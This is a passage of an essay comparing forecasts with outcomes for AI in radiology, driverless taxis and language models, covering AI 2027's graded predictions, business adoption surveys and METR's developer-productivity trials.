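In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples, would outdo them within five years. He added that it might take ten, a qualification people seldom repeat, but those ten years have also passed.

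Demand for radiologists rose instead. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* magazine in 2025 that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in radiology that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, and were the second-best-paid specialists in the country. By then, American regulators had authorized more than 700 AI tools for radiology.

In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together.

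Hinton's defense is partly fair. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its program, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. If "do better than radiologists" means beating them at one task in a test, the forecast came true within about a year. But success at one task isn't a good reason to stop training radiologists, so Hinton's advice relied on a much stronger claim about deployment.

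Most tools answer only one or a few questions about a scan, while a radiologist looks for anything that might be wrong. Tools may also do worse in a new hospital. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia and found that it could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in another's, so identifying the source improved the network's results on its original data but not elsewhere.

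Liability is another reason to keep a doctor involved. A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, and a company that sold software to replace the radiologist would have to accept much of that liability. One product, ChestLink, got European certification in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it rates as very clearly normal.

Radiologists also advise other doctors, supervise scans and carry out procedures. A time study in Vancouver by Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) found that radiologists spent about 36% of their working time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, this would free 18% of the working day, and each radiologist could handle about 22% more patients. If the number of scans grew by 3% a year, that growth would absorb the gain in less than seven years. Even if AI did all the interpretation, the same growth would absorb the gain in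 about fifteen years.

The best evidence for Hinton's revised view comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, software marked suspicious areas and picked out the mammograms that needed two readers. Radiologists using it did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. A health service could then hire fewer radiologists or, where there is a shortage, use the time saved to shorten waiting lists.

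American programs were training about a thousand radiologists a year. If they had followed the 2016 advice and stopped for five years, the country would have been about 5,000 radiologists short. Replacing them would have taken years, because a medical graduate needs at least five more years to qualify.

### What the carmakers promised

Engineers had shown that a car could drive itself long before companies promised to sell rides in one. Brooks remembers a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich, and he rode in one of Google's cars on a California highway in 2012. The table compares some of the promises that had target dates with what followed.

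| Company and date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people riding in driverless cars within five years | Public driverless rides near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Tesla, 2015 | Fully autonomous car in 2018, with regulators' approval by 2021 | Neither happened on time |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a taxi service in 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
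| GM, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Public rides in San Francisco in 2022; GM closed the business in December 2024 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | Up to a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 | None |
| Tesla, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Target cut to about 60 in November |

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, made all three of the company's promises. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports the 2015 promise. *This year, let's talk electric, not driverless* (2021) quotes a critic who correctly forecast zero robotaxis for 2020.

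These failures weren't unusual. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reviews twenty predictions about driverless cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due, and by his count none had come true, even late. His definition of "driverless" is strict, however, and a more generous grader might count Google's promise as kept, because its self-driving project, now called Waymo, began giving rides to selected families near Phoenix in April 2017, although an employee still sat at the wheel.

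Waymo, which now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, has met or exceeded its more recent promises. It promised two new cities for 2025 and added two, then promised five more for 2026 and added ten. Waymo was forecasting only a year ahead and repeating something it had already done, whereas Ford in 2016 had never run a driverless taxi.

### The taxis at the end of 2026

Waymo is far ahead of its American competitors. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that the company went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. Ridership therefore doubled about every nine months. But driverless taxis are still far from common use, since Waymo provides only about 70,000 rides a day in a country where people make hundreds of millions of car trips a day.

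| | Waymo | Zoox (owned by Amazon) | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with public service | 15 | 2 | 8, in Texas and Florida |
| Use | Over 500,000 paid rides a week | Over 1 million riders in total | Fewer paid miles in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first |
| Restrictions | No driverless freeway rides since November 11 | Federal limit of 2,500 cars a year | No permit for driverless passenger service in California |

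Zoox built its taxi from scratch, without a steering wheel or pedals. The taxi serves the public in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas, but in Santa Monica it serves only employees and their friends and families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

Tesla's position is harder to judge. By early November it offered rides without safety monitors in seven cities, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). It later added San Antonio, without saying whether staff would ride in the cars there. Some of these services are very small. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* lists more than 400 registered vehicles in Austin but 24 in Fort Worth and five in Miami. On November 17 Tesla had more vehicles than Waymo on the Texas register of driverless vehicles, 1,507 to 1,321, though a registered car isn't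 necessarily carrying riders, as Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes.

A count of cities also leaves out which trips passengers can take in each one. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five areas, but it suspended them all after California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three Waymos drove into a construction zone on November 5, and that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, who expects the loss of airport trips to hurt the company most.

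Despite these problems, Waymo's cars complete hundreds of thousands of trips a week without anyone at the wheel, but they do have human help. Brooks describes customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who go out to shut a door left open.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how much the cars could depend on this help. Waymo had programmed them to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended the service.

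Staffing is difficult because many cars can need help at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars each normally need one minute of help per hour, which keeps about 17 people busy on average. If a power cut makes every car request a minute of help every five minutes, the company needs 200 people. It can pay for staff who are idle most of the time, or it can make the cars request help less often, as Waymo decided to do.

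### Why a service took longer than a demonstration

A short demonstration of a driverless car almost never includes a rare event, even when there are many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event, such as a flooded road or a load sticking out of a truck, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average. It will meet an odd event of some kind about every 1,000 miles, so a ten-mile demonstration has a 99% chance of including none. After 100,000 miles of testing, the engineers will have seen only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds, and about nine in ten odd events will still be of a kind that is new to them. A fleet that drives three million miles a week, roughly Waymo's scale if its average ride is six miles, will meet about 3,000 odd events every week.

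Problems can also persist after a company first encounters them. California officials said that incidents similar to those in November had happened on May 18, and Waymo had already withdrawn from freeways for a time that month. It stopped service in San Antonio for five months after its cars got stuck on flooded roads.

Proving that the cars are safe takes even more driving, because fatal crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out the distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If fatalities occur at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver, a company needs enough miles without a death to bring that probability down to 5%:

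n = −ln(0.05)/r

American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so the required test distance, n, is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. A fleet covering three million miles a week would take less than two years, but a company can't responsibly put such a fleet on the road until it has good evidence of safety. After a major software update, the earlier miles may no longer count.

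Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in the county tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. But Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023, and fewer than 1% of the county's crashes in 2026 caused a suspected serious injury. These figures are encouraging, though they don't directly measure the risk of a fatal crash.

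Companies also need permission from several levels of government. American states decide whether a car may operate without a driver, while federal rules cover its design. Zoox could charge for rides only after it won a federal exemption in July 2026, the first for a purpose-built taxi with no steering wheel, according to *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026). *Robotaxi Service Expansion* (2026) reports that a council committee in Washington, D.C., began discussing whether to legalize driverless taxis in April 2026, after years of delays. Some officials in San Diego have asked California for more control over the taxis in their city.

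Legal permission probably wasn't the main obstacle to driverless cars at first. Texas has allowed cars without drivers since 2017 and prevents its cities from banning them, yet no company opened a driverless taxi service there until about five years later. Permission matters more now that the cars work well enough for companies to expand quickly.

Brooks (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, blames the delay in driverless cars on the approach as well as the difficulty. He argues that earlier changes in transport all came with new infrastructure, such as railroad tracks and airports, but enthusiasts assumed that driverless cars would use existing roads unchanged. He thinks the cars would have arrived sooner if cities had equipped the roads to help them. Transmitters at construction zones, for example, might well have kept Waymo's cars out. But cities would have had to buy and maintain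 the equipment for cars that hardly anyone owned, so it isn't obvious that this would have been faster.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published his predictions in *My Dated Predictions* on January 1, 2018, when many executives were still promising driverless cars within a few years. He has reviewed the list every January since, and in July 2026 he graded several predictions early. The table lists six of them.

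| Prediction from 2018 | Brooks's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and other limits | No earlier than 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis in ten major cities, in cars that people also drive at other times | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, but with its own fleet |
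| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo operates in 15 |
| Pickup and drop-off anywhere within a service area | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo came close in San Francisco by 2024, with remote help |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizable area | No earlier than 2027, but by 2031 | None has |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

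Brooks's record is much better than the executives', and he deserves credit for writing down dates and going back to check them. But he grades his own forecasts, and his scores depend heavily on whether a car with remote help counts as driverless.

Brooks counted such cars toward the 50 cities, but this made little difference because nobody was close to 50 under either definition. If he applied the same rule to the whole list, his date for the first taxi service would be three months too late, and his date for pickup and drop-off anywhere would be about eight years too late. He could still partly defend those dates, because the Phoenix service began in the suburbs and Waymo doesn't always stop where the passenger wants. On one ride, Brooks spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support and still didn't get dropped at his house. Even so, a grader should use one definition of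 "driverless" throughout.

The wording of Brooks's predictions also makes them less likely to fail. His table on cars contains 19 dates, of which fifteen are "no earlier than" and three are "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. All 18 of these would hold if transport never changed again. The remaining prediction, a ban on human drivers by 2031, is the only one that would fail if nothing changed, and Brooks says it is "in grave danger". He has also conceded that he was too optimistic in predicting that tourists would be making suborbital space flights more than once a week by 2026.

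A "no earlier than" prediction can therefore be proved wrong only if the event happens before the given date. Brooks will be equally right whether driverless taxis reach 50 cities in 2029 or in 2090. His predictions were still informative in 2018 because many people with money and expertise disagreed with them, and anyone who had bet with him against the executives would have done very well. They would be more informative if he had given a probability for each event, or a second date by which he expected it to have happened.

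At least one of Brooks's unscored remarks was clearly too pessimistic. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi with no steering wheel and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. Tesla opened rides in its two-seat Cybercab to the public in Austin that September and in Dallas in November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The service is small and federal regulators are investigating the car, so Brooks could say that the deployment isn't yet realistic, but a prediction that public rides were years away would have been wrong within nine months.

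He may also have graded the 50-city forecast too soon. In July he expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and he couldn't see how it would then grow fivefold in 2027. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it had reached 14 by September 2. If it ends the year with 15, it will have tripled in 2026 and will need to grow by a factor of 3.3 in 2027 to reach 50.

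Brooks will probably still be right, because Waymo would have to open 35 cities in 2027 after opening ten in 2026. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reports plans for just over a dozen more in the coming months, for a total of almost 30. If Waymo tripled its number of cities again, it would finish 2027 with 45. Whether Brooks is right could then depend on whether San Jose, which Waymo serves as part of the San Francisco area, counts as a separate city.

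## Language models: what they can do and how far they are used

A driverless taxi company has to build or convert its cars and get permission in each place it serves. A *language model*, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write prose or computer code, can reach anyone with an internet connection on the day its maker releases it. If vehicles and permits were the main reason driverless cars came late, language models should have spread much faster. Forecasters have also made many precise predictions about these models, some for dates that have already passed.

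### Forecasts of test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

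The experts clearly forecast too low a score, but the test had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best models at the time of the question had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of fifteen about 5% of the time. If four such models took the test independently, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did so. The score is therefore only a rough guide to how wrong the experts were about the models' ability.

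But experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests, which cover mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, according to a paper the institute published in September 2025. In spring 2026, both groups on the panel expected more impact from AI than they had in summer 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

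Other forecasters expected too much too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* grades dated claims by named people. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the grader marks "mostly false". Victor Taelin, a programmer, was willing to bet up to 100,000 that his own company would have human-level AI by the end of that year, but it didn't. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute's median expert also gave 60%, but to AI solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2040.

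One miss doesn't refute a 60% forecast. Forecasters also haven't all made the same mistake about AI. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, covers a group that expected higher scores for 2025 than the models achieved. Within the group, people who thought AI would match human abilities before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts. Epoch AI doesn't think the group as a whole should change its views much because of the overshoot.

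### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then far exceeds human abilities, all within 2027.

*AI 2027* contains many numerical forecasts precise enough to bet on, although its invented companies and plot make it look like a depiction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they started writing. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but it also gives graders something to check. Not everyone in the group shared the scenario's forecasts. Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, while the scenario has one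 in March 2027.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The AI 2027 scenario had the leading AI company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, six months after publication, which by simple division is a third of the predicted pace.

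| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85%, from a start of 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools, late 2025 | Well above the early 2025 level | About what the authors had assumed for early 2025 |

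Overall, the group put the pace of progress at about 65%. They grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power. A simple average of all fifteen would have been 75%.

One of the measures, the *time horizon*, has two very different grades. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. At an 80% success rate, coding horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 forecasting model. But the graph that the group published at the time contained an error, and horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace it showed. A strict grader should use the graph, since it was what readers saw.

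In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo uses 75% as a working figure. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the group also dropped some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 test scores. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, had been among the slowest items. The group also says the scenario did worse on politics than on technology. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but as far as the group can tell, it has not done so.

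A slower pace delays distant events more than near ones. If the scenario puts an event m months after publication and the world moves at a fraction s of the scenario's pace, the event comes m(1/s − 1) months late. An event 20 months out comes about seven months late at a pace of 75%, and about eleven months late at 65%. An event five years out comes 20 months late at 75%. At 65%, events take about 1.5 times as long as the scenario predicts (1/0.65), which is similar to the thesis students in Waterloo, who took 1.6 times as long as they expected.

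These errors are small compared with those for flying cars, but a forecast made in 2025 hasn't had time to be sixty years late. The most important predictions in *AI 2027*, such as AI that does all of a company's coding, aren't due until 2027. The early grades mostly measure how well *AI 2027* extended trends over a year or so.

The group also compared its numbers with a separate survey of forecasts for 2025. Those forecasters expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it scored 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. After radiology and driverless cars, one would have expected them to underestimate the test score and overestimate the revenue.

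### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths, depending on whom the researchers ask and what they count.

The U.S. Census Bureau runs the largest survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses and questions about 200,000 of them every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. This is the share of employees whose firm uses AI, and many of them may never use it themselves. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. That is more than twice the 18% of firms, partly because employees can use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't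 adopted AI.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had been through the bank's program for small businesses. The payments company Ramp counts how many of its American business customers pay for AI, and the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) reports Ramp's figures for October.

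| Group | Date | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms (Census) | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employees | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | AI in any business function | 32% |
| American individuals | Nov 2025 | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| Ramp's customers | Oct 2026 | Payment for AI | 56.8% |
| Firms in four countries (executives' answers) | Published Feb 2026 | Active use of AI | 69% |
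| Goldman Sachs program alumni | Aug 2026 | Use of AI in the business | 86% |

The Census figure is by far the best for American firms in general because its sample represents the whole country. Ramp's customers chose a digital payments service, so they are probably keener on new software than most firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) draws on Ramp's data but states that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI by September, which is a much broader claim than data on Ramp's customers can support.

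Even the Census figures are easy to misread, because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about AI in any business function, including marketing and accounts. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share of firms using AI, as measured by the old question, rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. If the two series are joined, adoption appears to nearly double in a couple of months, but most of that jump came from the change in wording.

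The old series also misled people in the other direction. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from it that the share weighted by employees had slipped by a point to 11%, with a sharp fall among the largest businesses, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Yet Allen found that the plain share of firms had grown by 68% in the year to September. Both can be true, since a few large firms weigh as much as thousands of small ones. In any case, the fall didn't last. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms with at least 250 employees at 37% in the spring of 2026. In Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, a chart of later Census data shows 40.7% by October. (Willison, a programmer, had one of OpenAI's models draw it.)

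Among all firms, the share measured by the new question grew slowly at first and was 19.8% at the beginning of May. The Census Bureau found no significant change since December among firms with fewer than 20 employees, which make up the great majority.

Firms have forecast their own use of AI quite well. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared their plans with what they did. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms said they would be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were. Firms surveyed around the end of 2025 implied a share of 22% within six months, which was slightly high or slightly early. Six months isn't long, and the totals could match even if some firms dropped their plans while others adopted AI without planning to. But this is a forecast of deployment with no obvious overshoot, made by people who knew their own budgets and had nothing to sell.

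Most of this use is shallow. The NBER version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions surveyed. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15% of the businesses had fully built AI into their main operations. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) summarizes a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use of AI in at least one function, but only 37% reported any gain in operating profit.

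McKinsey also asked about *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. An average for the whole economy hides this difference.

### Where the revenue comes from

The companies selling AI have grown quickly, which is odd if so many firms barely use it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's yearly revenue rate went from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. You and Bye think hardly any company of this size has ever grown faster.

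A small share of Ramp's customers account for most of the group's spending on AI. Half of the customers spend $16.32 or less per employee per month, less than many single subscriptions cost. In the top 1%, the median is $10,200, about 625 times as much. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the firms account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Many of these firms are technology companies, financial firms and venture-backed start-ups. Software engineering made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose.

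Revenue can therefore grow quickly while most firms use AI very little. Forecasters can use the number of firms adopting AI to judge how widely it has spread, and revenue to judge how much it is worth to its heaviest users. Engineering departments have been spending less since a peak in the summer, which may mean that AI tools are spreading more slowly among programmers. Customer service has offset some of this decline, rising from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October.

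Total spending rose by 1.65% in October, or about 22% a year if that continued. But the average price of processing text fell by 21% in the same month. If that price applied to everything the firms bought, they processed about 29% more text. Spending is therefore a poor measure of use when prices fall this fast, though a single month is weak evidence of the trend in either.

### Developers who felt faster

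Programmers are the heaviest users of AI at work, so any effect on output should show up among them first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested for such an effect in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do.

The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Because the developers had already described the tasks, they couldn't look more productive with AI by splitting the work into smaller pieces. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, between February and June 2025. When allowed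 to use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor, and Anthropic's models of the time.

The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. At these rates, the developers would expect a two-hour task to take about an hour and a half with AI, but it would take almost two hours and twenty-five minutes. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting 39% less time and machine learning specialists 38%.

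This striking result is imprecise because the study had so few developers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The developers also knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards, which leaves less for AI to add, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. In earlier experiments with artificial tasks, AI had made programmers faster by 21% to 56%, though the task in one was to build a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues stress that their result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models would slow anyone down.

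The more general finding is that the developers' impressions did not match the measurements. They had done the tasks themselves and still misjudged whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, so surveys in which people say how much faster AI makes them are unreliable.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was banned. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

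METR thinks the true speed-up is bigger than the estimate because these refusals left out the largest gains, and it is probably right. But this depends on the developers knowing which tasks AI would help with most, and in the first trial they were badly wrong about how much it helped. Some may have refused only because they found the work more pleasant with AI.

In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Speed and value differ because people also use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do, such as making an attractive chart of their data. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people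 who claimed AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could inspect the work of only two of them, and found nothing that justified the claim.

More code doesn't always mean more finished software. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that programs now pass their automatic checks after a change only 70.8% of the time, the lowest rate in five years. It argues that developers write more code than ever but get less of it into use. Outside software, nine in ten of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or about half a percent a year.

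### The dispute over the speed of change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI is a normal technology. In their view, models may improve quickly, but organizations adopt them more slowly because people have to change how they work. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research. That would produce better AI, which would speed up research further and eventually transform much else.

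Narayanan and Kapoor can cite almost all of the survey results as evidence for their view. Three years after chatbots became popular, about a fifth of American firms used AI, most of those used it for only a few tasks, and hardly any could measure a benefit. Language models needed no new roads or vehicles and few of the permits that delayed driverless cars, yet most firms were still slow to adopt them. Radiologists kept their jobs for similar reasons.

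Low adoption by most firms does little to weaken the AI Futures Project's argument, which depends on a few AI companies using their own products in research. Those companies are among the keenest users of AI in the world, and whether other businesses use it is not evidence of whether Anthropic's engineers work faster.

The group's best evidence is therefore the *coding uplift* at AI companies, the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all. The group assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals, and asks when it will reach the level of an "automated coder". At that point a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. If U is today's uplift, V the uplift at that milestone and D the doubling time, the wait is

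D × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were U = 2, V = 20 and D = 5 months. These values give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the date in the spring of 2028.

The result is not very sensitive to today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's second trial, as roughly the lowest possible value. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 reduces the excess over 1 by a factor of 25 but delays the milestone by only 23 months. The same effect kept large mistakes about what a product would need from causing large errors in forecasts of computing.

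The doubling time and the shape of the curve matter far more. The wait is three and a half years if the doubling time is ten months instead of five, and almost eleven years if uplift grows in a straight line at its present rate. The evidence for steady doubling is thin. It comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median among thirty of the heaviest users of its coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The group discounts these numbers heavily, which lengthens the doubling time from about two months to five. But they are still self-reports of the kind METR found to be wrong by some 40 percentage points.

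The AI Futures Project has already corrected its uplift estimate once. It says it wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its first trial, and set the uplift for early 2025 too high. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the group says this revision is the main reason uplift got its lowest grade, and that revenue was running further ahead of the scenario than before.

Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that extending the trends in time horizons, uplift and revenue gives similar dates for the automated coder. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the numbers for all three methods and put them into the same model. They admit they may have been biased toward what they already believed. Their forecasts have also moved a good deal. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three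 months. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but a shift of more than a year in one quarter is a reason not to put much confidence in the exact date.

Even if AI companies automate their research, the wider change would still depend on how hospitals, factories and government offices respond. The two sides disagree mainly about that response, and there is no direct evidence, because nobody has yet seen how organizations react to AI as good as the best human experts. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on how organizations have behaved so far. The AI Futures Project could answer that a firm has much less to reorganize if it can hire an AI that works like an employee.

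Either view could prove wrong. If the part of uplift above 1 doubles every five months, an uplift of 2 in August 2026 should become about 6.3 by August 2027. If a good experiment then found that AI companies' programmers worked only twice as fast with AI, that would be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's estimate. One commenter discussing *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) considers solid uplift studies better evidence than time horizons. Such an experiment will be hard to run if programmers refuse to work without AI, though METR suggests paying them more and keeping the trials short.

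The group has also made its forecasts harder to refute. Since August 2026, it has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts couldn't be tested if a government slowed development. The third author, Brendan Halstead, at least gives probabilities that can be scored, with a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

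Narayanan and Kapoor's position is harder to test because "their own pace" isn't a number, but the executives' forecast could serve as a benchmark. If productivity at ordinary firms rises by something like 1.4% by 2029, organizations will have adopted AI at their own pace. If it rises by 10%, and the bottom half of Ramp's customers are spending hundreds of dollars per employee instead of $16, it will be very hard to argue that AI spread at a normal speed.

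## How to put a date on AI deployment

One way to put a date on AI deployment is to ask when half of American firms will use AI. Half is roughly where common use begins, and the U.S. Census Bureau publishes a new estimate of that share every two weeks. Productivity figures for 2029 would be a slower and less direct test of how fast ordinary firms are taking up AI.

### Wording the question

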